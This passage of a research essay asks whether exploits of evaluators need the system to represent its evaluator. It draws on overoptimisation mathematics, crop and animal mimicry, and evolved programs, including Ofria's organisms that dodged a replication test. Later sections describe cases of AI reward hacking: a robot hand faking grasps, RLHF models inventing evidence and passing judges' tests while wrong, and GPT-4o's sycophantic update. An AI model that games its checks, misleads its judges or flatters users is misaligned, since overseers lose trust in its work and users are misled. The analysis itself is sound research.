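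Kwa and colleagues found that the scores one reward model with 7 billion parameters gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for strings of text with very high scores, and the best they found were not extreme. These results suggest that the scores have light tails, although the search could not cover the whole space of texts.

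Light-tailed errors guarantee a good outcome only if they are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think this independence doesn't hold in practice. Suppose an evaluator scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but middling ones erratically. Its errors can be normally distributed with mean zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores will go to middling outputs with large positive errors.

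### Best-of-n sampling

Reinforcement learning mixes selection with learning, because each update changes the system that produces the next outputs. *Best-of-n sampling* removes the learning. A developer draws n outputs for the same prompt from a model whose weights stay fixed, scores them with a filter, and keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a flaw that makes a filter score them above all others, and the filter keeps the highest-scoring of every 100 answers. The chance that at least one of the 100 contains the flaw is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A user who sees only the kept answers therefore sees an exploit about 63% of the time, although the model still produces exploits in only 1% of its answers.

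Selection on ordinary noise has a milder effect. In the equal-variance case above, the best-scoring of 100 outputs has an average score of about 3.5, of which 1.8 is true value. With a perfect measure, the selected output would have an average true value of 2.5.

Researchers measure how far the kept outputs depart from the model's usual ones by the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

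The formula follows from ranking the model's possible outputs by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank u. For the best of n draws to have rank u, one of the n must land there and the other n − 1 must land below it, each with probability u. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of outputs at that rank by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the selected outputs. The average of ln u over those outputs is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

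For n = 100, the result is 4.605 − 0.990 = 3.615. A kept output is therefore about 37 times as probable after selection as before, measured by the geometric mean. The result grows with the logarithm of n, so increasing the samples from 100 to 1,000 raises it only to 5.9.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, however many samples the developer draws. The formula is nearly exact when every output is very improbable and n is not too large, as is often the case for long texts.

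A frozen model might already have information about evaluators from its earlier training, so best-of-n doesn't by itself rule out that the model represents the evaluator. An experiment with robots comes close to ruling this out. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a fixed robot policy and a simulator that predicted the result of each candidate action and scored it for progress and safety. They then added errors only to the simulator, for example by randomly shifting the predicted positions of objects by about 10 centimetres. The policy had no access to these errors and could not have learned about them.

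One analysis reused the same saved candidates and kept only actions that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. The selected action was in fact unsafe in 95 decisions when there were 5 candidates to choose from, and in 161 when there were 75. The larger pool contained more dangerous actions that happened to look safe and score well, and the filter picked them out.

More selection still helped on average in these experiments. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, the share of episodes that the robot completed safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% under a perfect simulator. The simulator's errors removed about half of the possible gain. On some tasks, more selection made the results worse. When the robot had to place a banana, violations of the safety rules rose from 40% of episodes with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues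 picked out such tasks because they showed the effect strongly, so these tasks are not typical.

Results for language models also vary. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n increased. In simulations, *Whether or Where?* (2026) found no fall with normal errors up to 512 samples, but found one at all six correlation levels it tested when errors were clearly heavy-tailed. Even with heavy-tailed errors, best-of-n is partly protected because its multiplier, n × uⁿ⁻¹, never exceeds n, whereas the policies in *Catastrophic Goodhart* can multiply the probability of extremely rare outputs by an arbitrarily large factor. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the most severe failures for one broad class of heavy tails.

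### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the standard measurements of how true value changes as optimisation increases. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers and labelled the better one in each. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

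The proxy score kept rising in both cases, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fitted the gold score R, counted from zero at the start:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes the loss that eventually overtakes it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines more gradually. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

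They attribute the gap between proxy and gold scores in the early phase to regressional failure, and most of the later decline to extremal failure, as optimisation produces outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. Consistent with this, larger proxies had a smaller β. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they examined, and similarly suspect that error and true value are not independent, because outputs optimised for high error may have features that the gold model scores poorly.

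Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial failure to play a part, because they judged their models too weak for it. Their policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion, but the two policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gaps between their proxy and gold scores were almost identical. If the exploitation had depended on insight into the evaluator, one might have expected the larger model to exploit the proxy more. The evidence is weak, since there were only two sizes and both are small by present standards, but it fits the view that exploitation results from the proxy's errors and the amount of selection.

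Later research has found the rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubrics, which are written criteria for marking an answer. In its medical experiment, the gold score on questions outside the training set peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

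Other work suggests the pattern is less universal. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe the rise and fall as inevitable for best-of-n and related methods, but their theorem shows only that, as n increases, expected true value either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once. This also allows steady improvement, steady decline, or a fall followed by a rise. Changing the selection rule can also prevent the decline. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a variant that is less likely to select outputs the original model rarely produces, and its performance does not decline as n grows.

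Gao and colleagues had no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They found that the highest gold score a proxy can deliver grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons it was trained on. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases that square root by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that a developer should let the KL divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because going further adds risk without any gain that the data can support.

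Aouad and colleagues compare the whole process to using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a normal distribution. This analogy is close to the regressional case and involves no model of the evaluator. But it addresses only the height of the peak and does not explain the decline beyond it.

### Which errors selection finds

The error in this mathematics is a number, like the pass rates in the three-answer example, and the mathematics is the same whatever produces it. Goodhart's law gives good reason to expect selection to favour some error, but to predict a particular exploit we also need to know how much the evaluator overrates it and how often the policy produces it.

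Best-of-n shows how much the second fact matters. Selection multiplies an output's probability by at most n, so when n is 100, an exploit that the model produces once in a million attempts can make up at most one in 10,000 selected outputs, even if the filter scores it above everything else. Under the same filter, a crude flaw that the model produces 1% of the time makes up 63% of selected outputs. Reinforcement learning is not subject to this limit because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

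Selection can act on whole prompts as well as single outputs, and the error it favours may again be a simple one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised a score for agreement between a system's stated reasons and the reference reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had started to copy the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

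Goodhart's law allows for elaborate exploits but doesn't predict them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, arguing that as optimisation intensifies, policies progress from exploiting surface features such as length to strategically manipulating the judge, and eventually to tampering with tests and logs. That may be right for capable models, but it depends on what a policy can produce and learn, which the statistics of selection don't determine. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could carry out adversarial strategies.

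## Mimicry in weeds, animals and evolved programs

Living things offer better evidence than the statistics of selection about how elaborate an exploit can become when nothing in the system has information about the evaluator. A farmer who weeds a rice paddy by hand is an evaluator who leaves young plants that look like rice and pulls up the rest. The farmer wants to keep only rice but checks only whether a plant looks like rice, so a weed that does will pass, set seed and leave descendants with the same look. Plants have no brains, so the likeness cannot be explained by what the weed knows about farmers.

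### Weeds that look like crops

Biologists call this crop mimicry, or Vavilovian mimicry, after Nikolai Vavilov, the Russian botanist who described it in the early twentieth century. *Vavilovian Mimicry* (McElroy, 2014) divides it into three parts. The *model* is the crop, the *mimic* is the weed that resembles it, and the *operator*, or evaluator, is whatever tells the two apart.

Vavilov concluded that rye began as a weed in fields of wheat and barley. In McElroy's reconstruction, early farmers pulled up the rye they could recognise, which left the plants that looked most like the crop. Harvesting then favoured rye that kept its seeds until the farmers gathered them. In colder places with poor soil, rye outgrew the wheat and eventually became a crop. McElroy calls this an extreme case, since very few weeds become crops.

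Common vetch, a weed of lentil fields, normally has round seeds, but one form has flat seeds that people could not separate from lentils. In work published in 1959, the botanist Rowlands crossed the two forms and found round and flat seeds in the second generation in a ratio of three to one. That ratio usually means that a single gene makes the difference, so one genetic change was probably enough to defeat the sorting. The operator does not have to be a person. McElroy would also count weeds that survive a herbicide as mimics, with the herbicide as the operator. This stretches the word, because such a weed may resemble the crop only in its chemistry, but it is a case in which neither the mimic nor the evaluator has a mind.

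The most detailed genetic evidence comes from barnyard grass, a common weed of rice paddies. In 2017, a group led by Fan Longjiang at Zhejiang University grew more than 800 samples in an experimental paddy, with three replicates of each, to record how closely they resembled rice. The group repeated the work in 2018 with about 250 core samples, according to its account, *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*.

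Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) reports a genome comparison of 328 weed samples from the Yangtze River basin. It describes three groups: mimetic, non-mimetic and mixed. Non-mimetic plants sprawl, with crooked stem joints, loose leaves and red or purple stem bases. Mimetic plants have straight joints, compact leaves and green stem bases, and their side shoots, or tillers, grow at a narrow angle, so the plant stands upright like rice. The likeness is closest at the seedling stage, when farmers do much of their weeding.

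The mimetic plants separated from the non-mimetic ones about 1,000 years ago. They are less genetically diverse because they went through a bottleneck, when only a small part of the population left descendants. The researchers also found signs of selection in regions of the genome containing 87 genes thought to affect the plant's architecture, including LAZY1, a key gene for tiller angle.

These genetic signs indicate that selection took place, but not what did the selecting. The case for hand weeding rests partly on history. The date falls around the Song dynasty, when the population was growing rapidly and the Yangtze basin became China's economic centre. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* adds that a fast-maturing rice arrived from Southeast Asia around then and allowed two harvests a year, so farmers may have weeded more intensively. The biologist Kenneth Olsen,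 who worked on the study, also points to the southern United States, where ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed but the rice mimic has never become widespread. Olsen suggests this is because American rice farmers rely on machines, so a weed gains little by blending in. That is speculation, but it is what one would expect if farmers weeding by eye had done the selecting.

Even careless weeding could have had this effect. Suppose one weed in a million grows upright, and farmers pull up 90% of the sprawling weeds but only 80% of the upright ones. Upright weeds then survive twice as often. If both kinds breed true and set the same amount of seed, the ratio of upright to sprawling weeds doubles every season, and after 20 seasons about half the weeds are upright. Like the convincing errors in the three-answer example, the mimics spread because they pass more often than their competitors, even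 though farmers still catch most of them.

### Mimics that are only good enough

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless animal gains protection by resembling one that predators have reason to avoid. Many hoverflies have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp, and though the likeness is often poor, it can still protect them. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* (2007) recounts experiments from 1935 in which Mostler offered insects to inexperienced birds reared in a laboratory. At first the birds attacked both wasps and their mimics, but after an encounter with a wasp they avoided both wasps and rather crude mimics.

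One explanation for poor mimicry is that selection weakens once the predator is fooled. *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* (2023) describes this hypothesis as predicting that the pressure to improve falls as the mimic resembles its model more closely, and also as mistakes do the predator more harm. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) tested how close a likeness has to be. They scanned real flies and wasps, computed forms in between, printed them in colour and showed them to several predators. Wild great tits, which had learned to find mealworms under flies but not under wasps, could eventually distinguish a wasp from a figure that was 75% wasp. Praying mantises and crab spiders treated a figure halfway between fly and wasp much as they treated the wasp. A hoverfly that already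 looked halfway like a wasp would therefore gain little from a closer resemblance if only mantises hunted it, but would still gain if hungry great tits did.

A mimic also needs to resemble its model only in the features that the predator uses. When Taylor and colleagues varied colour, size, shape and pattern separately, young chickens responded mainly to colour and, to a lesser extent, to size. Selection by such a predator would leave a mimic's shape and pattern less accurate.

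Exploits in trained systems can be crude for the same reason, and a crude exploit may be enough to pass the check. But crudeness is not good evidence that the system lacks information about its evaluator, because a cheat who knew exactly what the check required would also have no reason to do more.

### Reasons that the organism does not have

We naturally explain a mimic by giving a reason. For example, the grass has a green stem because farmers pull up plants with red ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such reasons *free-floating rationales*. They explain why a trait exists, but neither the organism nor anyone else has them in mind.

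*Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) compares a lobster trap with the sieve that a caddis fly larva uses to catch food in water. The two have similar features for similar reasons. The trap's designers understood most of those reasons, and someone wrote them down in a patent application. Nothing represented the reasons for the sieve's features, either in the larva's brain or in the process of natural selection. A cuckoo chick likewise doesn't need to know why it pushes its host's eggs out of the nest, though it gets more food as a result.

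Dennett introduced the term "free-floating rationale" in a 1983 article, which William Benzon quotes at length in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (2015). Some ground-nesting birds act as if they had a broken wing when a predator approaches, drawing it away from their chicks. Dennett argues that to deceive the predator deliberately, a bird would have to realise that the predator will soon find the chicks, that it would chase the parent instead if it expected to catch her, and that it would expect this if she seemed unable to fly. He considers it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons like this, and more plausible that the bird sees a predator and feels an urge to do the broken-wing dance. The dance still exists because it deceives predators, so Dennett keeps the rationale but attributes it to the evolving genotype instead of the bird.

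Rationales of this kind can support predictions. Some moths have eye-like markings that startle birds. Dennett wouldn't expect to find such markings where the only predators are bats, since a clever deceiver would not waste a visual trick on an animal that doesn't rely on sight to hunt. *Nature's Mind* (2005), a blog post on Dennett's idea, applies the same reasoning to ants, which carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect oleic acid, a chemical that corpses give off. The post argues that if corpses had released a different chemical, the ants would probably have evolved to respond to that one. A commenter replied that they might well have evolved a different strategy altogether. A rationale can therefore identify a problem that selection is likely to solve, but it is a much less reliable guide to the solution.

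Benzon accepts nearly all of this but objects to the term "free-floating rationale" because it treats a pattern of interaction between bird, chicks and predator as a thing that exists in the world. Benzon would say that the rationale is an idea in the observer's mind that corresponds to a real pattern. On both views the bird does not represent the rationale, and the explanation of exploits requires only that.

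Free-floating rationales also weaken one common argument for the rival view. A developer might ask what a cunning programmer would do with a test suite that counts only failures, and correctly predict that the model will mark difficult tests as skipped. This success is evidence that skipping improves the result under that check, but it does not show that the model reasoned as the programmer would. Similarly, the absence of eye spots on moths hunted only by bats does not show that moths think about bats.

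Dennett warns that people often credit animals with more understanding than they need, and that others react by crediting them with too little. Experiments on each species have to establish where its abilities end.

### Programs that evolved to pass their tests

Digital evolution is closer to AI training than biological evolution is. Researchers keep a population of computer programs, copy the better ones with random changes and discard the worse ones. In engineering work, a *fitness function* scores each program to determine which are better. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from such work, chosen from 90 submissions, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked for surprises, so the collection is evidence of what can happen but not of how often.

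In one anecdote, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. GenProg's fitness function counted how many tests a candidate repair passed, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains no numbers out of order.

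Other exploits in the collection look more aggressive. In another GenProg experiment, candidates scored well if their output closely matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave it and all its peers a perfect score. When a project limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

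In a student competition at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997, programs played a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. A human player who did this would almost certainly be trying to crash the opponent. The network's only input was the state of the board, so it had no information about its opponents' memory. Its way of encoding moves happened to allow very distant ones, and selection favoured networks that made them.

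Evolved systems can also pick up cues. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune rewarded neural networks for learning which objects were food and which were poison. Some networks scored well although they ignored nearly all the information about the objects. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had last brought a reward. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

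In one case from the collection, Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, which were self-copying programs, cope with high mutation rates. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to separate this advantage from robustness to harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent replication rates from improving. Whenever an organism mutated, the system paused and timed how fast the mutant copied itself in a test environment isolated from the rest of the population. The system eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

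Replication rates held steady at first, as Ofria intended, but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They appeared not to replicate at all in the test, so the system did not remove them, and they replicated faster than their parents in the normal environment.

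Ofria first drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the normal environment, so that the inputs no longer distinguished the two. This helped, but replication rates kept improving. Certain tasks sped up replication, and the organisms now performed them only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test. If it passed, it could perform the task later and replicate faster. Since the system tested organisms only when they mutated, exact copies of a survivor would have inherited its advantage without being tested.

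The fix that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. A fast replicator could no longer survive by replicating slowly in a separate test.

Each new strategy in Ofria's experiment spread only because organisms that had it survived the check then in use. If a language model behaved like this, many observers would conclude that it was hiding its abilities from its examiners and had changed tactics when they caught on. The random strategy requires less information than the earlier one, though it looks more sophisticated, because the organisms no longer had to detect the test inputs. They behaved in the same random way whether or not they were being tested.

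### Does a mimic represent its dupe?

A philosopher could object that mimics do represent the animals and people they fool. Anyone who studied rice-like barnyard grass could work out that people had weeded by eye, judging plants by their posture and stem colour. The plant's form carries this information because weeders shaped it. Likewise, a trained network's weights carry information about the check that shaped them.

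Some theories of mental content strengthen the objection. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan each hold, roughly, that what an inner state is about depends on its function, which in turn depends on its history of selection or learning. A green stem has a function in this sense, since green stems spread because they look like rice. *Nature's Mind* accordingly grants the ants' behaviour "a weak sort of intentionality", in that it is about removing dead nestmates even though the ants have no concept of death. A trained habit of skipping tests could, in the same weak sense, be about getting past the test counter.

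A function alone does not make something a representation, even on Millikan's theory. The theory also requires a *consumer*, a part of the system that uses the state and normally does its own job successfully only when the state matches the way things are. The grass's stem is green whether or not anyone is weeding, and no part of the grass uses that colour as a sign of anything.

The broader sense, in which carrying information is enough to count as representation, would also make the dispute about exploits pointless. Every product of selection carries some information about what selected it, so every exploit would represent its evaluator by definition. Nobody could then use the claim that an exploit represents its evaluator to predict what a system will do when the evaluator changes.

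The definition adopted at the start therefore requires that the system use the information to choose its output. Ofria's first organisms barely meet it, because something in them detected the test inputs and altered their behaviour, which makes them a clear case of a cue response. The same test with different inputs would have exposed them. *Nature's Mind* says the stronger kind of intentionality depends on *decoupled* representations, which keep a description of how things are separate from any particular response, so that an animal can combine the description with its goals and decide what to do. This is close to the earlier account of a belief about the evaluator.

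The explanation depends on using "representation" in this demanding sense. It is compatible with weights carrying traces of the evaluator and with some exploits depending on cues. The stronger form of the explanation is that no belief about the evaluator guides the exploit.

Denying representation is easy to defend for a grass stem but harder for a neural network. The stem plays no part in any choice, while a network's weights produce every output. The weights may store the fact that graders count failed tests but not skipped ones, and the network may retrieve that fact while it writes code. Knowing that training shaped the weights doesn't settle whether this happens.

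Philosophers also disagree about whether there is a sharp line between cues and beliefs. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett discusses Jonathan Bennett's proposal to credit an animal with a concept of getting food if it behaves in a certain way across many different situations that share only the fact that the behaviour gets food. Dennett replies that one theorist may see a single concept where another sees a long list of separate reflexes. He thinks that real systems, including engineers, only approximate the ideal of responding to reasons, some more closely than others.

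Bennett also asks when we may expect cases beyond those already observed. That question is still useful here even if cues and beliefs differ only in degree, because experimenters can measure how well a model handles evaluators unlike any in its training.

### Where the analogy with evolution breaks down

The replicator equation describes both weeds selected by a farmer and answers selected by a grader, but it leaves out where new variants come from. In evolution, mutations do not occur because they would be useful. Dennett says that if the right sort of variation turns up, selection will keep it. Weeding in the Yangtze basin could favor upright, green-stemmed plants only once they appeared, and it had hundreds of generations in which to accumulate small changes.

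A language model's first attempts at a task can contain complete exploits that random changes to a program would almost never produce, because its pretraining text includes explanations of how tests work and accounts of cheating. Gradient descent also changes the weights in a direction calculated to make outputs that scored well more probable, whereas genetic mutations occur regardless of whether they help. A training run can establish a new behaviour within a few hundred steps.

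This difference helps the selection explanation in one respect. The explanation's main difficulty is that training can reinforce an exploit only after it occurs, and pretraining makes many exploits more likely to occur. A model can also reproduce a trick without understanding why it works. Dennett observes in the 2009 paper that language can pass information along a chain of people who do not really understand what they repeat. A programmer who knew exactly what a test counted may have described a way around it, and the model may have learned the description as a habit. In that case the reason for the exploit was not free-floating, since the programmer had it in mind, but the model's behaviour may still not depend on a belief about its evaluator.

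In another respect, the difference helps the rival view. The text that supplies ready-made exploits also supplies information about graders, which a model could use to devise its own exploit. A weed cannot devise anything, and an individual weed cannot change its appearance when the farmer begins to look at roots. Only the population changes, over generations, whereas a language model can process a description of a new grader and alter its next answer with no change to its weights.

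Digital evolution removes some of these differences. The evaluator is a program, as it often is in AI training. Results can arrive within days, which answers the objection that selection needs a thousand years to produce a convincing fake. But GenProg generated its candidates by changing code at random, so its results do not show what a system will do once it has read about software tests.

The analogy has a deeper weakness. We know that barnyard grass has no beliefs about farmers because plants have nothing to hold beliefs with, not because of the mimicry. Given that knowledge, the mimicry shows that a close fit to an evaluator can arise without such beliefs. Whether a language model has such beliefs is in dispute, and examples from weeds and hoverflies cannot establish that it lacks them.

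Suppose a language model, asked to repair a faulty sorting program, submits one that always returns an empty list. Its code could be identical to GenProg's and would earn the same score. GenProg arrived at it through random changes and a count of passed tests. The language model might have done something similar, with training reinforcing an output that happened to pass. It might also have repeated a trick from its pretraining text, or read the tests, noticed that they check only the order of the numbers, and written the shortest program that would satisfy them. GenProg shows that selection alone can produce this exploit, so the submitted code is not enough to establish that the model reasoned about the tests. But GenProg's example doesn't show how likely such reasoning is, and it is a serious possibility for a model that can read the tests.

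## Trained systems that misled the people judging them

Trained systems that misled the people judging them have had anywhere from no information about those people to a great deal. A simulated robot hand that learned in 2017 to look as if it were grasping things had no information about its judges, whereas a chatbot that flattered its users in 2025 had their messages as input.

### The robot hand

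In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without a hand-written reward function. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and used reinforcement learning to train the policy against it.

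OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, the robot held its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was grasping the object.

The training signal recorded which clip people chose but not why. The network gives each moment of a clip a reward and adds these up to a total R. It then predicts that a person will prefer clip A to clip B with probability

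e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Suppose that, three times out of four, people choose a clip with the hand in front of the object over one with the hand beside it. The network fits these choices best if the first clip's total is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The difference would be the same for a clip of a real grasp that people preferred equally often.

The policy received observations of its environment and produced actions. It did not receive the clips or people's choices, and it started by acting at random, with no earlier training that could have taught it about cameras or viewers. It therefore had no information from which to build a model of a viewer.

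Selection accounts for the behaviour without a representation of the evaluator. A flat picture doesn't show depth, so a hand almost anywhere on the line from the camera to the object can seem to touch it, but only a few positions allow a real grip. Random movement probably produced the false grasp much more often than the real one. OpenAI wrote that such policies "trick the evaluators", which describes the effect correctly. The trick had what Dennett calls a free-floating rationale, a reason why it worked that the policy didn't need to represent.

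The same method failed differently in the video game Pong. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless rallies. That behaviour exploited the reward network, and the remedy was to keep asking people for new comparisons. New comparisons would not have corrected the robot hand, because people looking at the same camera view would have been fooled again. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

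### Persuasive wrong answers

Language models are harder to assess because pretraining gives them a lot of information about people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at a task or only at convincing people.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained the model against two learned reward models in separate runs. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

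The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this check to imitate human judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

After training, 35 people judged the answers about passages and ten students judged the programs. They had three minutes for each answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

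| Task and training signal | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rate (last column) rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. People approved of the models' outputs more often in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

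RLHF mostly refined faults the models already had. Before RLHF, the question-answering model already invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments more consistent.

The programs are better evidence for the rival view. Before RLHF, incorrect programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote. Afterwards, they could pass all three to five of a judge's tests, even though the model had no access to those tests. Wen and colleagues suggest that models may learn to predict the tests people write. But training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and the judges also wrote simple tests, so the programs could pass without the model predicting anything about the judges.

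The models never encountered these judges during training, and their inputs described the tasks but not the people who would assess the results. They might still have used general knowledge of what readers find convincing. Wen and colleagues did not vary the models' information about their evaluator to test this. When they changed the reward to true correctness, people accepted wrong outputs far less often. The misleading behaviour therefore depended on the faulty training signal, as the selection explanation predicts. However, a model that reasoned about its evaluator might also have behaved differently under a better signal.

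Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with RLHF. This result is consistent with those models having no internal plan to deceive, but it is weak evidence because a probe can also fail when it measures the wrong signal.

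### When the reward model cannot see the story

Critics who later inspected the code and re-ran part of the QuALITY experiment argued that much of the effect came from flaws in the set-up. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it couldn't check whether the story supported the argument.

The model in training had a similar problem, because the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it rated about 88% of them insufficient. When the critics ran the original code themselves, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

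The critics then gave both models the full stories. They also switched to a newer language model that could read texts that long, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the exploitation disappeared.

When the critics kept the newer model and prompts but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near chance. The original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return, so the missing text was not its only cause. But a model that learned only to persuade could also stay near chance. Testing whether its arguments misled people would require human judges, and the critics did not repeat the human study. They re-ran only the version with the general reward model, and said they would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts to the programming problems explained most of the effect there.

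The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. Real judges with limited time cannot check every answer against a long text, so the team had withheld the text to imitate them. It had not instructed the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for doing so. The team added that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and it still maintained that the deception was unintended.

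The critics' objection is serious if the aim is to estimate how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, because developers normally try to give a reward model enough information to recognise a correct answer. But the flaw makes the experiment more informative about the selection explanation, because it shows what happens when the truth can barely affect the score.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a fifth of its arguments are persuasive, for right and wrong answers alike. The reward model passes 80% of persuasive arguments and 40% of clumsy ones. Under the replicator equation, accuracy stays at 50% throughout training, but by time 10, 93% of the arguments are persuasive and the pass rate has risen from 48% to 77%. Selection acts only on persuasiveness because nothing else affects the score. A person with only three minutes to check the story will then probably accept more of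 the wrong answers, although nothing in the calculation represents that person.

The critics did not dispute that training on human feedback can reward a system for misleading people. They noted that this had already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

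The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was OpenAI's own early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

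OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the users' response. The decision to release was therefore a second round of selection, this time among whole models, and it again favoured what users liked.

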